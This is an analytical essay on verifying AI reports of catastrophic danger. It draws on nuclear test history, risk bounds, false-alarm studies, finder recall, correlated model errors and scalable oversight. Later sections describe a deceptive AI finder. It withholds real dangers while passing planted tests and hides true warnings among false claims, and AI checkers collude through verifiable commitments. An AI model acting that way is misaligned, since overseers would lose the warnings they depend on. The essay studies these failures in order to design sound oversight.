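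Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946. They didn't try to simulate an explosion. They compared the rate at which hot air would gain energy with the rate at which it would lose energy, and wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose a value that made the danger look worse:

- They concentrated on collisions between nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air and release much more energy than the other nuclei in it.
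- Nobody had measured how often these collisions cause a reaction, so they assumed that every collision did, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
- They assumed that all of this energy stayed where the reaction had released it and helped to keep the air hot.
- For the losses, they calculated how quickly electrons in the hot air would radiate energy away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that almost none of it would return.

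Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that, at every temperature, losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". But the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

The physicists therefore added a second argument, about size. A small pocket of hot air would lose the particles that carry the energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius. Such a sphere contains roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to a temperature of 10 MeV would take about 6 × 10³² MeV, the energy released by completely fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger volume, the escaping radiation would also collide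 with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

They also looked for reactions they might have left out. An explosion over the sea could raise clouds of steam and put far more hydrogen into the air, so they checked collisions between hydrogen and nitrogen and found that these couldn't add enough energy to matter. They still acknowledged a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

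Anyone who understood the physics could check this argument in a few days without setting off a bomb. But it covered only the reactions its authors had thought of.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, an overlooked reaction caused a disaster. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

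The Castle Bravo bomb used a new lithium fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the safety of particle colliders, explains that about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7, and that the scientists' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. In the explosion, the lithium-7 reacted and greatly increased the yield. Published accounts disagree about the details, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact reason for the miscalculation was still classified.

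Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) estimates that about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The fallout also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Some islands remained uninhabitable for years.

The forecast was wrong because the world model was missing a reaction, not because the problem was undecidable or chaotic. An experiment with a small amount of lithium-7 could have revealed the reaction. Running the model again would have produced the same low forecast, even with a valid proof that the computer had followed the model correctly. A consequence can go unnoticed until people run the plan because nobody asked the right question beforehand, even if they could have answered it.

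Bravo also illustrates a weakness of staged release. A plan can seem to be a modest step beyond the last one because its size is similar, even though its ingredients have changed in a way that matters. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of about 10 megatons, more than the forecast for Bravo. But that bomb used liquid deuterium, so its success provided no evidence about lithium.

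The two nuclear calculations required different degrees of accuracy. To forecast Bravo's yield, the scientists had to include every important reaction, and leaving one out made the answer wrong by a factor of more than two. The atmospheric calculation only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and the physicists who did it deliberately overestimated the gains. An error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 at the highest temperatures, but no bomb could heat enough air to those temperatures. Someone trying to show that a plan is safe can often make this kind of argument more robust than a forecast, because overestimating the danger doesn't undermine the conclusion that the plan is safe.

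### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful bound may contain a mistake, and a formula from Ord and colleagues accounts for this. In their example, a report estimates a risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 10⁻³ chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 10⁻³ if so. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁶. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a lower estimate in the report would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, described the odds of a black-hole disaster as below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the total by only about 0.1%.

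The 10⁻³ chance of a flaw is probably too low for a published argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, but Bravo's designers made an error in physics even though they knew the stakes.

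The risk that remains if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. When an argument puts a risk close to zero, the true figure can't be much lower. Ord and his co-authors make this point in reply to the obvious objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the risk look too high. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that when an argument fails, people are left with whatever they believed before they heard it. For example, misunderstanding how a lottery works doesn't improve someone's chance of winning it.

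This limits how much alarm the formula can justify. If people had good reason to put a risk at one in a billion before they heard the argument, a flaw in the argument returns them to that estimate, and the total in the example stays at about 10⁻⁹. The formula matters most when the argument is the main reason to believe a plan is safe, as was roughly the case with Bravo's yield and would be with a new catalyst.

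In one case, involving particle colliders, the flaw was real but the conclusion survived. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. They pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions across the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars, and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is more than a million times the physicists' limit on the annual risk.

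Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only observe that their own planet has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would still find that their planet had never been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The same gap exists in any argument that an irreversible plan must be safe because nothing like it has destroyed the world so far.

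Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. They argued first that several physical theories agree that any such holes would evaporate at once. If the holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and damaged it if they were dangerous. If the holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or cosmic rays would have produced similar holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

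If each of three arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. The real chance is higher because the same people wrote all three and relied on some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any single one, but still wanted specialists from outside physics to examine them before anyone considered the matter settled.

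They also suggest testing a model that predicts a rare disaster by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. For a new catalyst, the sealed-flask experiment could be such a test if the finder predicted its result beforehand. If the designers of Bravo had used their model to predict what neutrons would do to a few grams of lithium-7, it would have predicted nothing important, and an experiment could have shown that the prediction was wrong.

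## False alarms, withheld findings and searches that find nothing

The physicists at Los Alamos had one danger to examine, but an AI finder could report a thousand in an afternoon. A checker who judges each of them fairly well may still be wrong about most of the ones the checker accepts as real.

### A thousand claims, five of them real

Suppose a finder submits 1,000 claims, and five describe real dangers. The checker accepts 90% of real claims and 5% of false ones. On average, it accepts 4.5 real claims and about 50 of the 995 false ones, so only about one in twelve accepted claims is real. For half of the accepted claims to be real, the checker could accept only about one in 220 false claims.

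A second check of the accepted claims helps. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about four real claims and 2.5 false ones remain. But if the first checker accepted a false claim because it sounded convincing, the second probably will too.

The total cost of checking can also exceed the cost of searching. Suppose a team could find a real danger by itself in 200 hours, while checking a claim takes two hours. Checking looks a hundred times cheaper. But only one claim in 200 is real, and the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of those, so each confirmed danger takes about 444 hours of checking. Let s be the hours needed to find a danger unaided, c the hours needed to check a claim, p the share of claims that are real and a the share of real claims that the checker accepts. Checking is cheaper than searching only if:

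c / (p × a) < s

In this example, more than about 1.1% of the claims would have to be real.

Quick rejections greatly reduce checking time. If 900 of the false claims fail a ten-minute calculation like the mass balance, checking all 1,000 claims takes about 350 hours, or 78 hours per confirmed danger. However, a finder trained to get its claims accepted would learn to avoid errors that a ten-minute calculation exposes.

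*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a similar imbalance, in which computing keeps making work cheaper to produce but verifying it still takes human time. It adds that automating junior jobs removes the practice through which people become expert enough to verify work. The argument is theoretical and the paper doesn't measure the effect, but it suggests that checkers could become scarcer just as claims multiply.

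One remedy is to penalize finders for false claims. If an accepted claim earned five points and a rejected one lost a point, a finder facing this checker would gain by submitting a claim only if it was at least 14% likely to be real. That would eliminate most of the thousand, but it would also discourage a finder from reporting a 10% chance of human extinction, which people would want to know about. Finders could attach a probability to each claim instead, but people could usually score those probabilities only against the checker's verdicts, because testing them against real outcomes would mean letting the catastrophe happen.

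### Warnings that critics called false

Much depends on the share of claims that are real, and past warnings might seem a useful guide to it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which governments had acted against an environmental or health danger that didn't exist. By searching the literature and interviewing experts, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm or over-regulation.

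They accepted a case as a false positive only if it met two conditions. Authorities had to have taken regulatory measures, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

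| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

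The other three false positives were food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. The ozone entry comes from a book published in 1994, seven years after the flights that linked Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their figures support only the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation have proved few of their examples. The researchers started with alleged false alarms instead of all warnings, so the four cases out of 88 are not a false-alarm rate. Their definition also leaves out the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though the claim led many British parents to refuse it.

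The 28 real risks are disputed too. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that this version counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

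A study that started with warnings found many more false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. If the checker who accepts 90% of real claims and 5% of false ones had judged these 31 warnings, about 96% of those accepted would have been real, compared with 8% of the accepted claims from the AI finder. So how far people can trust an accepted claim depends heavily on who submitted it.

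Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was true. But all of his cases had already become public issues, which usually takes time and effort. A finder can produce claims with almost no effort, so a much larger share of them could be false.

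The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came, and reached 40 million people. It stopped after vaccinated people turned out to have a higher rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

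Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong on the evidence of the time. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. A few officials rejected this during a break in the meeting because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Like forbidding a system to release new catalysts, storing the vaccine would have been a response to an unconfirmed danger that did little harm if the danger wasn't real. In this case, though, waiting could have led to deaths if it was.

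### When a search finds nothing

If a finder searches an objective and reports nothing, the checker has no plan to test. The result is still evidence, but its strength depends on the finder's recall.

Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that an objective has a dangerous implication. For simplicity, assume that there is at most one and that the finder raises no false alarms. If its recall is r, the chance that a danger exists after a search finds nothing is:

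0.3(1 − r) / [0.3(1 − r) + 0.7]

Suppose a goal has a 30% chance of having a dangerous implication, and the finder never raises a false alarm. If the finder has 90% recall and finds nothing, the chance that a danger exists falls to about 4%. With 50% recall, it falls to about 18%. To bring the chance down to 1%, the finder would need a recall of about 97.6%. To bring it down to one in a million, the finder could miss only about one danger in 430,000.

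The checker's mistakes weaken the evidence further. People usually learn that no claim has passed the check, but the finder may have reported a real danger that the checker rejected. If the finder reports 90% of dangers and the checker accepts 90% of those, together they catch 81% of dangers, and the chance that a danger remains is about 7.5%.

Repeating the search helps only if each run has a fresh chance of success. Ten independent searches with 50% recall would reduce the 30% to about 0.04%. But if the finder lacks a concept needed to recognise a tenth of all dangers, repeating the search can't reduce the 30% below about 4%.

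### Measuring recall

Researchers can estimate recall by taking objectives that seem harmless, altering each one so that it has a known dangerous implication, and counting how many of these implications the finder reports. If it reports 45 out of 50, its estimated recall is 90%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

Such tests are necessary because a finder whose reports are usually right may still miss most of what it should find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six AI judges could tell when another AI had failed at a long task. On software tasks, 66% of the runs that Claude Opus 4.6 marked as failures were failures, but it caught only 31.7% of all failures. On scientific tasks, every failure it reported was real, so a checker who saw only those reports would have had no reason to suspect that it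 had missed others. If a danger finder caught 31.7% of dangers, a search that found nothing would lower the chance of danger only from 30% to about 23%.

Tests with planted dangers probably overestimate recall, because people can only plant dangers they have thought of. Suppose 80% of real dangers resemble the planted ones, and the finder reports 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Its true recall is then 74% rather than 90%, and the chance of danger after an empty search is 10% rather than 4%. Planting more dangers of the familiar kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the overestimate.

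A second method estimates how many dangers were missed by comparing two finders, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked ones are in a later catch. Suppose finder A reports 40 real dangers, finder B reports 30, and 24 are on both lists. A found 24 of B's 30, which suggests that A's recall is 80%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they found 46, so about four remain undiscovered.

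This calculation assumes that the dangers B found are no easier for A to find than other dangers. If there are another 30 dangers that neither A nor B could find, the true total is 80 and A's recall is 50%, but neither list changes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) shows how the choice of finders can affect the estimate. It compared the errors that AI reviewers found in the same material. When one model reviewed it in two separate sessions, 52% to 62% of the errors found in either session appeared in both. For two different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%.

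If two reviewers make the same number of findings, an overlap of 52% means that each found 69% of what the other found. An overlap of 41%, roughly the average between different models, means that each found 58%. The fish method would therefore give a higher estimate of recall from two runs of one model than from two different models, even though people learn less from the first pair about what the model consistently misses. The paper notes that differences in the number of findings per model could also explain the lower overlap.

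### Blind spots that models share

Using finders from different companies does not make their mistakes independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models sharing a developer. Models judging other models' answers also tended to accept mistakes they would have made themselves, so a checker who relies on an AI assistant could accept a finder's error.

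*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and found that pairs that wrote more differently agreed less on wrong answers. The researchers measured how differently two models write by how well a program could compress their answers together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, which is still above chance. They didn't test whether a team of dissimilar models would perform better.

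Forecasting is closer to judging an objective's consequences than answering multiple-choice questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 53% when the correlation is 0.2 but by about 15% when it is 0.77, so consulting three models is only slightly better than consulting one.

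The pattern appears in software too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement possible with independent errors.

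A second model is still useful for checking answers. Small models often give wrong answers confidently, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model would assign those answers a low probability. On one set of exam questions, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one in 73% of comparisons. The first model's own uncertainty distinguished them in only 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason to recheck an answer, though agreement is less reassuring. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small, exploratory comparison in which four models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions. The wrong answers that GPT and Claude models shared were often confident ones.

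Most of these studies measure shared wrong answers, whereas finders that all miss a danger share an omission. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty questions. But the effect of a shared blind spot is easy to calculate. If three independent finders each have 50% recall and none reports anything, a 30% chance of danger falls to about 5%. If all three are instead blind to the same 30% of dangers and search independently for the rest, still with 50% overall recall each, the chance falls only to about 12%. A hundred more finders with the same blind spot would lower it only to about 11%.

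### What a finder keeps to itself

A finder may also recognise a danger and not report it. Unlike with a false claim, the checker then has nothing to test and would have to repeat the search, even if the danger would have been easy to check once reported.

A finder can withhold true claims without having a hidden motive. If it is trained with rewards for claims that checkers accept, and checkers regularly reject true claims that sound absurd, it will learn to leave such claims out. Researchers might counteract this by also rewarding the finder for reporting planted dangers that checkers find implausible, but only for dangers the researchers already know to be real.

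A finder with aims of its own might keep quiet because it wants the dangerous plan to go ahead. In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, even about how capable it is. Such a finder could report every planted danger it recognised as a test and withhold the real one. Suppose a finder has 90% recall when honest, but there is a 10% chance that it would withhold any real danger. An empty search then leaves about a 7.5% chance that a danger exists, compared with 4% for a finder known to be honest. A better score on the planted dangers wouldn't remove this difference if the finder could tell which dangers were planted.

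Planted dangers that the finder can't distinguish from real ones would make withholding riskier. Even then, a danger that the finder withheld would look the same as one it had missed.

A dishonest finder could also hide a real danger by reporting it among many false alarms. If checkers have time to check only 100 of 1,000 claims and choose them at random, a true claim has a 90% chance of going unchecked. The finder could later truthfully say that it had given a warning.

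### Paying finders to expose one another

Competition gives finders a reason to report the dangers they know about. People could reward a second finder for each confirmed danger it reports that the first did not, and for each false claim it refutes. If the second reported a danger that the first had withheld, the first would lose the reward without keeping the danger secret. If three finders each had an independent 10% chance of withholding a danger they all knew about, the chance that all three withheld it would be one in 1,000.

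If only the first finder to report a danger is paid, the others have no reason to report it again, so nobody can use the overlap between their lists to estimate what share of the dangers they have found. A better scheme would be to have each finder submit its list before seeing the others' and to pay for duplicates too.

Yudkowsky objects that this kind of scheme stops working once the systems are advanced enough to reason about one another's code. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by exposing it. People couldn't join the bargain because they couldn't verify the commitment. Similarly, two finders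 might keep quiet about a plan that would benefit them more than any reward people could offer.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong for the systems he has in mind, but it requires that both systems have aims the catastrophe would serve, and that each can confirm the other will keep its side of the bargain. He acknowledges that the second condition excludes human-level intelligences. A finder that cared only about its reward for the current claim would not meet the first condition, because it would have no use for half the universe.

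Agents already cooperate in simpler ways. Those that attacked Hugging Face needed only ordinary messages to do it. Nobody was rewarding them for exposing one another, so the incident doesn't show that competition would have failed, but it is a reason to keep competing finders from communicating. That precaution may not be enough if the finders are copies of one model, because copies facing the same choice may all decide to keep quiet without exchanging a message.

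## What scalable oversight needs from the asymmetry

Even if finders reported every danger they knew about, people would still have to judge the reports. The slogan that checking is easier than finding can stand for three different assumptions:

- Checking a claim takes less effort or ability than finding it.
- Checking is easy enough for the people who have to do it, in the time they have.
- Checking stays easy enough as finders improve.

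Suppose a team has 200 hours to check a danger claim before it must approve or reject an objective. One year's finder makes claims that would take a person 1,000 hours to find and 50 to check, so the team has time to spare. The next year's finder makes more complex claims that would take 10,000 hours to find and 500 to check. Checking is still twenty times faster than finding, but the team can no longer finish before it must decide.

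A lack of time is easier to fix than a lack of ability. A panel of laypeople might not think of a certain danger in a hundred years, yet judge reports of it correctly 55% of the time. Judging is much easier for them than finding, but their verdicts are barely better than chance. Similarly, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points for them.

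### What each method relies on

All the main methods of scalable oversight assume that checking is easier than finding, but they differ in what the person checking has to do.

| Method | What the person judges | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct human review | The whole claim, unaided | The person can follow the claim |
| AI-written critiques | A flaw that an AI has pointed out | The AI can explain the flaws it detects, and the person can recognise a correct explanation |
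| Recursive reward modelling | The whole claim, with help from AI assistants | Helping to judge a task stays easier than doing it, and the assistants' errors don't build up |
| Debate | A small part of a long argument | The debaters can narrow the dispute to a part the person can judge, however capable they become |

Direct review can't keep up with better finders, and it may also be harder when the work comes from an AI. Carlsmith points out that researchers who review a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, and not just to please them. If they lack that evidence about an AI, they have to learn more from the work itself.

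Critiques make the person's task smaller, but the critic still has to improve as the finder does. Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to guarantee this. In debate, the opponent is usually as capable as the finder. Recursive reward modelling uses each generation of AI to help people check the next.

### Recursive reward modelling

In ordinary reward modelling, people rate examples of an AI's behaviour, and a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then learns to behave in ways that the reward model rates highly, so people don't have to rate everything it does. The method fails if people can't judge the behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), which proposed the recursive version, gives the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects are delayed.

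The recursive version trains a series of agents:

1. People train the first agent on a task simple enough for them to judge unaided.
2. That agent helps them to judge the work of a second agent, which does a harder task.
3. The second agent helps them to judge a third, and so on.

For example, rating an AI's fantasy novels would mean reading every one. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. To check a danger claim, one assistant might calculate the mass balance while another compared the claim's figures with published measurements.

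The assistants have to cover everything that matters. Leike and his co-authors warn that if people fail to assess some aspect of the work, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an undesirable direction. For instance, if nobody assessed whether a plan would score well on the objective, a finder could learn to submit lethal plans that no system would have a reason to choose. Leike and his co-authors suggest that one agent could list the aspects to assess while another looked for omissions. But the second agent would be searching for something people had missed, so its recall would be as uncertain as a finder's.

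They also leave open whether errors accumulate. Suppose each agent adds one percentage point of error to what it inherits from the previous agent. If it inherits half of that agent's error, its total error never exceeds 2%. If the inherited error instead grows by half at each step, the eighth agent is wrong about 49% of the time. Leike and his co-authors hope that training agents to look for mistakes would keep the errors small. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it "a very open question" whether even an ideal version of the process would produce an aligned system.

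The 2018 paper assumes that evaluating is easier than doing but notes an exception for yes-or-no answers. These take no effort to produce, while checking one may require solving the whole problem. Asking for an explanation, such as the plan and causal steps behind a claim of danger, usually makes evaluating the easier task again.

Recursive help could also make it easier to test the strong danger claim, that some catastrophic plan scores higher than every harmless one. The finder proposes a catastrophic plan, an assistant searches for a harmless plan that scores at least as well, and the person compares the two. If the assistant finds one, the proposed plan doesn't establish the claim, and the finder needs another catastrophic plan that scores higher than the harmless one. If the assistant finds nothing, the person has to trust that it didn't miss one.

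### Can people check a decisive plan?

Yudkowsky thinks people will be unable to check the AI outputs that matter most. He is interested in what he calls pivotal acts, which would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument in the MIRI essay runs roughly as follows:

- If people could already carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need an AI to plan it.
- The AI's plan must therefore use facts about the world that people don't know.
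- People who don't know those facts can't work out all of the plan's results.

He concludes that no pivotal output is both checkable by humans and safe to use once they have checked it. He adds that an AI whose actions people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that field.

The second step is doubtful. People may have all the relevant facts and need an AI only because they lack the time to search. For example, a computer can find a timetable without clashes that nobody knew before, but the timetable doesn't depend on any unknown law of nature. The last step is stronger, but it concerns all of the plan's results. People who could never approve such a plan might still be able to confirm one way it would kill them, unless that danger also depended on facts they didn't know.

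In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues from experience that checking research is easier than producing it. He also rejects the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. People could then check many modest outputs without ever having to approve a decisive plan. This second argument seems to be his better reply, because it works even if Yudkowsky is right about decisive plans.

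Readers of Christiano's post objected that his examples mostly lack an adversary. A physicist who proposes a theory usually isn't trying to hide a flaw in it, and detecting fraud or espionage may be at least as hard as committing them. Christiano answered that someone who tries hard to make computer chips that look useful to people will usually end up making useful ones. Making useless chips that fool people is possible but harder, and recognising a good argument that the chips are useless is easier than making such chips.

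His answer is less convincing for an objective, because nobody can safely try out an objective the way they could a chip. If an AI is rewarded for proposing objectives that people think are safe, making a dangerous one look safe may be easier than finding a safe one.

Christiano concedes that people can't check some outputs. In a footnote, he says an AI might tamper with sensors by using facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. He also says some bad actions may have no recognisable consequences for many years. So he and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether people will need to rely on such outputs before AI has helped them become better at checking.

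### Work that people can test and work they can only think about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, people judge success by a measurement, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can run further experiments or use formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about the work. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

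He thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and persistent. Much alignment research is experimental, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying threats that nobody can test yet or judging overall safety from many experiments. He hopes that automated experimental researchers could first test and improve oversight methods, which people could then use on the conceptual work.

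Wentworth objected in the comments on the essay that normal science also depends on conceptual work. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only have produced the same two figures. He thinks the shorter figure was for how quickly the chemical drifted out of the gap between the cells, and that researchers had wrongly assumed reabsorption had cleared it. Someone who relied on experiments alone could have made many more measurements without noticing the assumption.

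Carlsmith replied that he was classifying research by the tools available for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. If an AI pointed out the mistaken assumption, people could probably test whether the AI was right. Wentworth answered that he can usually verify an AI's report that a paper has missed something important, but can't verify its report that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith and Wentworth are both right about the cases they have in mind. Carlsmith's scheme explains why a report of a specific mistake can be easy to check, even if finding it took great insight. Wentworth's objection is about recall, and it applies to experimental research as much as to philosophy.

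Predicting the effects of an objective sounds like futurism, which would put every danger claim in Carlsmith's most difficult category. But a claim's steps can belong to different categories:

| Question within a danger claim | How people can judge it |
|---|---|
| Would the nitric-acid reaction make the sea too acidic? | Calculation |
| Does a catalyst use up oxygen in a sealed flask? | Experiment |
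| Do CFCs reach the stratosphere? | Measurement |
| Would mirror bacteria spread through ecosystems? | Experiments on related molecules and organisms, then argument |
| How would people respond to a plan unlike any before it? | Mostly argument |
| Would a lower birth rate be a catastrophe? | Argument |
| Are there other dangers that nobody has reported? | Mostly argument |

A finder makes its claim easier to check whenever it uses a calculation or measurement in place of a step that people can only argue about. But if even one step remains that people can only argue about, the checker can't be more confident in the whole claim than in that step.

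### Automated alignment research in 2026

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI systems can take over alignment research. In May, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave a pessimistic view in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The group includes Irving, one of the inventors of debate. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next is pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no AI was sabotaging the work.

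Their argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. A task can be fuzzy but easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can easily tell whether a picture contains one. Deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable model is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

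Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a new AI has a hidden objective, and ten papers each report a result that would be half as likely if the AI had one as if it didn't. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.04%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than a single paper, it falls only to about 18%. Even if each paper's own result is correct, treating the papers as independent could make the overall estimate too low by a factor of more than 400.

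Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to notice than mistakes in human research. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model being tested. AI systems may share more errors because they share training data, and they can produce more work than people have time to review.

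Science has survived many errors of judgement because later work corrected them. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. But a mistaken belief that a powerful AI is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone had a chance to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as AI systems produce more complicated work and gain more ways to misbehave.

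Debate or recursive reward modelling would probably not be enough, according to the paper. Both methods divide a difficult question into easier ones, but some of those still require judgement, and neither method has a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. The paper argues this without measuring how often such failures would occur. Most of it is about showing that an AI is safe. A claim that an AI is dangerous needs less evidence if one plan and a short chain of steps are enough to establish it, but if it depends on many inconclusive studies, those are just as hard to combine.

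The optimistic evidence came from Anthropic in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. The copies tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five copies worked on each problem in parallel. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score.

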